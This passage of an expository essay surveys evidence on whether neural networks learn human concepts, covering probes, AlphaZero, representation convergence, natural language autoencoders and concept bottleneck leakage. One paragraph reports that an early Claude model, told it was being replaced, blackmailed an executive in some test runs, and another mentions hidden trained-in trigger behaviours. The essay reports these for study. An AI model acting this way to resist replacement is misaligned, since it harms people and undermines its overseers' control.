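3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, with activation vector $h(x)$, calculate whether a tiny step along $v$ would raise the zebra score $s$. It would if $\nabla s(h(x)) \cdot v$ is positive.
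5. Find the fraction of zebra photographs for which it is positive. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with many different sets of random pictures, and keep the result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues found that stripes raised the score for zebras and red raised the score for fire engines in networks whose only training labels were object names.

TCAV goes further than an ordinary probe because step 4 involves the network's own output. But step 3 gives it a weakness, which the free bird layer illustrates. The direction $v = (½, −½, ½)$ reads wing colour off that layer exactly. A full step along $v$ increases "dark wings" by 0.75, but it also reduces "hooked beak" and "large" by 0.25 each, because the units mix the three concepts. If a species score depends only on how straight the beak is, it rises with every step along $v$. The TCAV score for dark wings is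 then 1, even though wing colour has no effect on the species score.

An image classifier also isn't a clean test of the second view, because people chose the object names it learned from. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a better test case, a network that learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. They trained linear probes to predict the values of a broad range of human chess concepts from the network's activations at different layers and stages of training. Many of the concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the scoring formula of a conventional chess program. As AlphaZero improved, the probes predicted many of the concepts much more accurately. In the abstract, which AI Impacts quotes, McGrath and colleagues call this evidence that the network acquires human knowledge as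 it trains.

A linear probe could read the balance of material directly from AlphaZero's input, because the input lists the pieces square by square and the balance is a weighted count of them. A threat of checkmate isn't a simple count, so a probe that detects one inside the network is stronger evidence that the network learned the concept. Chess is also close to an ideal case for the second view, because strong players refined concepts such as king safety to help them win games, and AlphaZero was trained for the same purpose. Few human concepts outside games serve such a simple purpose.

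### From decoding to use

The usual limits of probes apply to the chess results. A probe for king safety may find a direction that AlphaZero's later layers do not use. The probe may also have found a correlate of king safety, such as the activity of enemy pieces, which are often active when a king is exposed. Only an intervention could show that the network uses king safety to evaluate a position.

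Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tried both decoding and removal on language models. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied the probe to a different model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on which problems they included. The probe's small advantage over guessing makes the contrast between decoding and removal less dramatic. Also, a model doesn't obviously need to represent whether its answer will be correct in order to produce the answer.

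The best evidence that a large network contains and uses human concepts comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged its activation vectors for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. This left one "emotion vector" for each word.

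The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a message in which a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the stated dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors also varied in ways that resembled human ratings of 45 emotions from an earlier study. The main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people found the emotion, and the second at 0.66 with how intense they found it. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

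Their interventions are harder to explain away. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had correlated most strongly with the model's preferences before any intervention also shifted them the most (r = 0.85).

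In another test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does so. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. So at least some of these vectors meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept, since they respond to the right situations and changing them changes what the model does. The experiments don't address whether the model feels anything.

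The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about decoding. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it. Its accuracy on five kinds of held-out dialogue ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

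The emotion study gives the second view some support, because Claude developed usable directions for human concepts without being trained on labels for its internal activations. But Claude learned from human writing, in which people constantly name, describe and act on emotions. One of the commenters on Wentworth's post had expected this kind of result, arguing that training a network to predict English captions pushes it to learn the abstractions of English. The study is therefore little evidence of what a network would learn from the world without people's descriptions of it. AlphaZero did learn without such descriptions, but the evidence there shows only that human concepts can be decoded from its activations. Both studies also began with a list of human concepts, so neither could show how much of what the network represents is missing from the list.

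### Do networks converge?

If the world's structure determines which features are worth learning, separately trained networks should learn similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as different shadows of the same events.

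They supported the idea with an idealised learner that gives similar vectors to things that occur together. Under suitable conditions, training makes the similarity of two items $a$ and $b$ equal to

$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

which depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, these co-occurrences would be the same for pictures as for captions, and an image network and a text network would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument can hold only approximately.

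To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap. Take 1,024 images with captions, and run the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model. For image $i$, find the set $N^X_k(i)$ of the $k = 10$ images whose activation vectors are closest to its own. Find the corresponding set $N^Y_k(i)$ for its caption. The score is the average fraction that the two sets share:

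$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^X_k(i) \cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}.$$

An image with three of its ten neighbours in common contributes 0.3 to the score. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues computed the score for every pair of layers, kept the highest, and found that this highest score rose with the language model's ability. Even the best scores were only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as a lot.

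Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate similarity scores. One measure it affects badly is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between items and equals 1 if the tables match up to scale. When layers have many units relative to the number of items, even unrelated activations give a positive CKA. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to choose from, which raises the highest score by luck alone. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. They took as a threshold $\tau$ the value that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$ to

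$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

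In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the items using the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also rose with model ability. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly captures local structure.

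Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration itself. Shuffled data produce higher CKA in layers whose activations spread over more dimensions, so the highest score after shuffling tends to come from those layers, even if the highest real score came from others. If this chance level grows faster than the real score as models get bigger, subtracting it can turn a rise into a fall. In the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Calibration did not reverse the trend when Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level is the same for every layer, so its rise seems reliable. Whether networks also converge globally is unsettled.

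The number of items also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on much larger collections if $k$ stays at 10, but not if $k$ grows in proportion. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 images but 0.001% of a million, so matching them in the larger collection requires agreement on much finer distinctions. Two models might both place a crow closer to other birds than to bridges, but differ in which photographs of crows they place closest together. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to these finer distinctions.

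A result from untrained networks is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, against 0.864 between versions with random weights. They did not calibrate these scores, and with 800 problems and models that are often thousands of units wide, chance could account for much of the CKA. But chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, which was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435) and has a chance level below 0.01. They concluded that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training makes the models less alike. This doesn't contradict Huh and colleagues, who found that similarity between vision and language models rises with the models' ability. But it does mean that high similarity between two language models is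 not, by itself, evidence that they have learned the same things about the world.

### Agreement with whom?

Even perfect convergence between networks would support only one of Wentworth's claims. Human-compatibility needs separate evidence, and neighbour overlap is poorly suited to providing it. The rotated bird layer from the previous section has the same distances between birds as the original, so the two layers have a neighbour overlap of 1. Yet unit 1 represents "dark wings" in one layer and nothing a person would name in the other.

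Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and for horses in bad light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. Complete agreement between two networks with this state would not help decide between these readings. Landau and Keren argue that deciding requires looking at how the rest of the system uses the state.

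Comparing images with text involves human concepts indirectly, because people wrote the text. Some of the vision models that Gröger and colleagues tested had also learned from human labels or captions, but others, such as DINOv2, had learned from images alone. If such a model groups photographs the way a language model groups their captions, it has found some of the structure that people put into words. But the vision and language models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, so most of the finer structure remains unaccounted for. Networks that learn from similar photographs could also all pick up a texture that people overlook, which would raise their agreement with one another just as learning the concept "wing" would.

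## The view that networks use features people have no concept for

The third view predicts that every network will pick up some features that people overlook, such as a particular texture. Its proponents accept that networks also learn some human concepts, but they think people have named only a small part of the features that predict well.

Freiesleben gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could rely on overall shape, or on cues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could rely on a quirk of the data set, such as a background colour that appears behind most of the shoes. Or it could rely on a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but people ignore. Unlike the background colour, this texture is a real property of sweaters, and it still helps to identify them in new photographs.

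Suppose the texture shows up in 90% of sweater photographs and 10% of shoe photographs. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common and the cues are independent, the evidence adds up as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{sweater} \mid \text{cues})}{P(\text{shoe} \mid \text{cues})} = \sum_i \log \frac{P(\text{cue}_i \mid \text{sweater})}{P(\text{cue}_i \mid \text{shoe})}.$$

The texture adds log 9 to the sum when it is present, and pleats with the same percentages would add the same amount. The sum does not depend on whether people have a word for the cue. One such cue gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right about 97% of the time, so a network that adds the texture to two cues people notice does better than one that uses either of those cues alone.

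Human concepts have to meet other requirements, because people need to learn them from a few examples, apply them from across a room and explain them to each other. Freiesleben suggests that people ignore the texture of sweaters because other features are more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance. Viewing distance also limits how far Wentworth's argument about physics applies. Noise wipes out fine detail before it reaches a distant observer, but an image classifier receives every pixel of a close-up photograph, so it can use that detail.

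Freiesleben concludes, partly from two observations, that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. Engineers routinely reuse part of a trained network for a new task with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned only the quirks of its first data set. But noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, which would not happen if the classifier relied only on the features people use.

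Boge (2023), whose position Freiesleben summarises, doubts that networks learn concepts. He thinks they develop "functional concept proxies", which stand in for concepts in certain contexts but lack their meaning and their relations to other concepts. For example, a network that sorts product photographs might have a state that functions as the concept "sweater" but has no connection to wool, knitting or cold weather. On this account, some apparent matches between networks and people hold only for a particular task. Boge also thinks that networks can develop proxies for scientific concepts that people have not formed and may have no access to.

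### How foreign a feature can be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the disagreement with sets. $C_M$ is the set of concepts a machine can use, and $C_H$ is the set of concepts a person understands. The machine's unfamiliar concepts, $C_M \setminus C_H$, are those it can use but the person doesn't understand. People could come to understand some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, $C_A$, meaning concepts that affect what the machine does but that nobody can translate into human terms.

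A feature outside the human vocabulary may be foreign to different degrees. It may be unnamed, like the sweater texture, which people could learn to spot if someone pointed it out. It may be unwieldy, meaning that an accurate description exists but is too long to be of much use. Or it may be alien, meaning that no description would make a person understand it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts, but they concede that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept. They compare relying on such descriptions to having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. Their argument is about unnamed and unwieldy features and doesn't require alien ones.

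In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) claim that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations and support the claim partly with a counting argument. A property of a layer divides its possible states into those that have the property and those that don't, so a layer with $N$ states has $2^N$ properties. A layer of ten on-off units has 1,024 states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties, a number with 309 digits. If activations could take any real value, there would be more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties would have no finite description.

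Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that no network uses, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained network represents. The argument is also weak when applied to the properties that networks do use. A real network's weights are a finite list of numbers, so anything it computes has at least one finite description, the calculation itself. That description may be unwieldy, and a counting argument can't show whether a person could ever understand the feature.

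Their argument about how researchers search is more persuasive. Probes and concept activation vectors both start from a concept that someone has chosen, so researchers learn little from their success about what else is in the network. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the network instead. Researchers would look for an internal structure that recurs across many inputs and changes the network's behaviour when they alter it, and only then try to say what it means. If the structure's role is stable but people's labels for it remain weak or inconsistent, it is a candidate for a feature people have no concept for.

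One imagined example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers all three, but the feature might follow a more precise pattern that nobody has a concept for. Such a feature might receive inconsistent labels, but a poor labelling method could also produce them, so a feature that seems to match no human concept may only lack a name.

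### Patterns too faint to see

The best-known evidence for non-human features comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who trained image classifiers on photographs in which the only useful signal was invisible to people. For example, they changed the pixels of a dog photograph very slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. They did this for a whole data set, trained a new network on the altered photographs, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

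In the strictest version, all the photographs of one category received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would therefore have labeled ordinary photographs of dogs as cats. Instead, the new network classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. It must have learned something from the faint changes that is also present in real photographs of cats. The invisible patterns were clearly more than noise, although training on them fell far short of the roughly 95% accuracy that ordinary training reaches on the same test.

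This is good evidence that networks can use predictive features that people don't use, but it doesn't show that those features are beyond human understanding. People can't see ultraviolet light, for example, but they understand it well and can measure it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the patterns have a short description. Freiesleben, citing later work by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, treats whether people could understand them as an open question. He takes one suggestion about what they are from a 2022 paper by Bowers and colleagues, which reports that networks are more likely to use complex textures than shape, and local shape than the shape of the whole object. If the patterns are textures and local shapes, many of them may be unnamed features that a microscope or a computer could make visible.

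Freiesleben also concludes from such examples that a classifier may detect a real regularity but give it too much weight. Even if some texture on the panda does resemble a gibbon's, the panda's shape should outweigh it. Wentworth could add that such regularities are fragile, since changes too small to see can reverse them. A network whose inputs passed through more noise would gain less from relying on them.

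### Chess ideas that people could learn

Chess is a better test of whether people can learn a network's own concepts, because strong players can try the concepts out and a chess program can check the moves. Earlier work had found human concepts such as king safety in AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

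They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A concept that explained the difference was likely to be one that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with several it had rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in one of the network's late layers such that

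$$v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activation vectors for the chosen and the rejected continuation. (They reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece.) Among the directions that fit, they favoured those that involved few units.

This produced many candidates, including known concepts and patterns that applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues first tested whether a concept could help another player. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice of move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they plotted, such students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.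 This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between top human players, and ran them all through the network. In one late layer, the activation vectors from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, even though the positions spanned almost the same number (728 and 730). They kept a concept only if they could consistently reconstruct its direction more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

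Finally, four grandmasters, who had all won world championship titles, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried new positions. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would play. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to start regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

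This is evidence for unnamed features that people can learn. The features may not be very foreign, because Schut and colleagues found that many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. The study also tested only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from learning to expect unconventional moves. It provides almost no evidence about alien concepts. The student in the first filter was a network, so a concept that only networks can learn might have passed it. The grandmasters' improvement shows that they learned some of the surviving concepts, but not that they could have learned all of them. The eliminated candidates aren't evidence of alien concepts either, since many were probably too familiar or too specific to be useful.

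### New words for a language model

Researchers can also look for unfamiliar concepts by asking a language model what something means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added invented words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers trained only the embeddings of the new words and left the rest of the model unchanged.

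The training examples for one new word were ordinary questions, each followed by a request for the kind of answer the word named, and every answer was about one sentence long. The model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences. When the request included the trained word, that average moved 98% of the way to the length of the example answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

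This looks like a mistake, so Hewitt and colleagues tested it by asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer". The average length fell to 15.8 sentences, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The median answer from a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity in both models but not for people. Similarly, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it flatter the user somewhat more.

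The result shows that a model can associate a familiar English word with an unexpected behaviour. But the behaviour is brevity, which people understand and which the researchers chose. People can quickly learn what "lack" does to these models, so this is at most a mild example of an unnamed feature.

The same experiments provide some evidence that ordinary language is enough. Hewitt and colleagues asked the model a series of open questions about each new word, had Gemini summarise its answers as a set of instructions, and put the instructions in place of the word. On average across seven concepts, the trained words closed 92% of the gap, the written instructions 83%, and the first single-word synonym only 25%. Descriptions of several sentences therefore recovered most of the new words' effect, as one would expect if the concepts were a little awkward to express but still understandable to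 people.

Another word came closer to a machine's own concept. It stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the trained word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. A person can define this concept in one sentence but would have to run Gemini to apply it reliably. It is a plausible example of an unwieldy feature, although the researchers taught it to Gemma rather than finding it there.

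### Translating activations into English

All of this evidence is compatible with the reply that people can eventually put into words whatever a network represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for entire activation vectors, without choosing concepts in advance. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a vector $\hat{h}$ that should be as close as possible to $h$.

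Training has two stages:

1. Another model writes summaries of many text snippets, describing what a language model would need to keep track of to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries.
2. The two then train together on new activation vectors. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the remaining error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the first stage.

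Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. After the second, the scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8, so the squared error was 20 to 40% of what it would be for someone who always guessed the average.

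This is a strong result for translation, because the scores seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly each time. A secret code in the wording would probably not have survived these changes. The text can also reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B about the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from a verbalizer's descriptions of its activations than from the original text.

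But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what that activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs, which skipped the first stage of training, the verbalizer's output became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose. The finished verbalizers write fluent English because of their starting point and the penalty on changes of style. But they make many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not noticeably reduce how often they did so. Their claims about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details.

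Descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tracked results on several tests during training, and all of them improved at first. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating a book's historical period and at giving a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

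Interventions provide a check that doesn't depend on reconstruction alone. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers would be penalised, reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, so the text captured something that affects the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that the result doesn't show whether this is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency to produce certain outputs.

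Using these results as evidence against alien concepts is further complicated because the reconstructor is a modified copy of the model under study, so it may understand words in ways that people don't. If a verbalizer described an activation as "lack", the reconstructor might recover a feature for brevity while a human reader thought of scarcity. The paraphrasing and translation tests make it unlikely that this happens on a large scale, but they can't rule it out for particular features.

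The 20 to 40% of the variance that the text fails to recover doesn't establish that alien concepts exist, either. Some of it may be fine detail that would fit in a longer description, and some may disappear with better training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that part of what a model represents is "unverbalizable", such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. Such information could matter a great deal while accounting for very little variance. An alien feature would also be hard to recognise with this method, because the verbalizer would still write the closest English description it could, and whatever that description missed would be mixed in with other reconstruction errors.

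## Whether concept labels fix what a unit means

Describing a network's features after training is hard, and the descriptions may be wrong. The first view recommends using concept labels to name the features before training. That works only if a unit trained on the label "bone spur" represents bone spurs and nothing else, and experiments on concept bottleneck models give several reasons to doubt that it does.

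### The first results

In early experiments, Koh and colleagues found that predicting concepts first lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all. On knee X-rays, with arthritis grades from 0 to 3, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On bird photographs, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Bird models whose concept units were trained only on the concept labels had error rates of about 24%.

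Koh and colleagues then overwrote the model's concept values with the labels to simulate an expert correcting it. Correcting two of the ten X-ray variables cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, though only after corrections to several groups of attributes. The bird results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same labels.

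But replacing one X-ray model's predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. This model was trained with a weight on concept errors of λ = 0.01 instead of 1. If its units had represented only their concepts, the true values should have reduced the error, so the second part of the network evidently depended on something else in the predicted values.

### How a wing score can encode a species

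Suppose blue jays and indigo buntings are equally common in the training photographs, both have the label "blue wing", and no other concept unit separates them. The "blue wing" unit outputs 0.71 for jays and 0.74 for buntings. Both scores round to "yes", so the unit's concept accuracy is perfect. But if the output layer multiplies the score by 1,000 and subtracts 725, it gets −15 for a jay and +15 for a bunting, which is enough to tell the two species apart almost with certainty. This is an example of leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept in its name.

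Training rewards it. The usual concept loss for a "yes" label is −log of the score. A score of 0.725 for both species would cost 0.3216 per photograph, and the split scores cost 0.3218 on average. In return for that increase of 0.0002, the task loss falls from log 2, or about 0.69, to almost nothing. (Further training would push both scores towards 1, but 0.97 and 0.98 would work just as well.)

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, described an extreme case in which the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, the concepts were "4" and "5", and the data contained no 4s or 5s. The correct label for both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, which gave no information about the answer, yet a network could still predict the answer better from the soft scores than from rounded ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept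 bottleneck models* (2022) reports similar experiments on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50%, the rate for guessing, when the concept values had to be yes or no.

Rounding does not fully prevent leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues warned may persist whatever form the concept values take. A yes-or-no unit's mistakes can still carry information about the species, for example if it wrongly indicates blue wings more often for one species than for another.

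### Evidence from the wrong part of the bird

A unit can also agree with its label for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The map for the wing concept covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), found that the bird's eye was particularly important to some concept predictions with no obvious connection to eyes.

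Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods may be a poor fit for concept bottlenecks, so saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes an experiment that does not depend on these maps, in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image that showed a concept. The models still gave values for the hidden concept.

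The bird labels encourage a network to infer one feature from others. If every crow has the label "black legs", a network that recognises a crow's head can get the leg label right without looking at the legs. The "black legs" unit then means something closer to "belongs to a species with black legs". Predicting black legs is sensible when long grass hides a crow's legs, but it would be wrong for a crow whose legs are visibly pale.

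*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the evidence visible. Its network cuts the image into parts, matches each part to one of a limited set of example images, and gives the part that example's concept values. "Red" then means "looks like example 1 or example 2", and a person who disagrees can relabel or delete an example. Pixels outside a part cannot affect the concepts assigned to it. However, a neural network still does the matching, and its measure of similarity may differ from a person's.

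### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a version of their concept-task score, which for a single concept is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(S;Y) - I(C;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

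where $C$ is the true concept, $S$ is the network's value for it, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. A negative result counts as 0. In the jay and bunting example, the true concept is the same for both species, so $I(C;Y) = 0$. The soft score identifies the species, which is worth one bit, and the total uncertainty is also one bit. The leakage score is therefore 1, the maximum. Rounding the soft score reduces it to 0. A companion score measures how much more two concept values reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

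The formula compares amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about, so a unit that lost some information about wings and gained an equal amount about beaks could score 0. A network can also score low while ignoring its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzynski, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.05 and the leakiest variant scored 0.11. A design that predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts scored lowest, at 0.002.

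Mutual information is also hard to estimate from a limited number of examples. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a related measure, mostly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a simpler definition, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. For jays and buntings the best possible accuracy is 50%, so a model that is always right has a surplus of 50 percentage points. But on real photographs nobody knows the best possible accuracy exactly. The paper's remedy is to let a designer specify which concepts may affect which answers and to remove all other connections, so that "T-shirt", for example, depends only on "tops".

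### A penalty on everything else

Concept training leaves a unit free to carry information besides its concept. To remove that freedom, Almudévar and colleagues penalize $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that unit $j$ still contains about the image once the concept is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to $(z_j - 3)^2$ when the label is "yes" and $(z_j + 3)^2$ when it is "no", where $z_j$ is the unit's value before noise. During training they also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Jays and buntings now share a target of 3, so any gap between their values incurs a penalty, and the noise obscures a small gap.

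To test this, they gave the models only some of the task-relevant properties as concepts and withheld the rest. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about the withheld properties the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the withheld properties were the floor and wall colours. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories.

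| | Standard network | Bottleneck model | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
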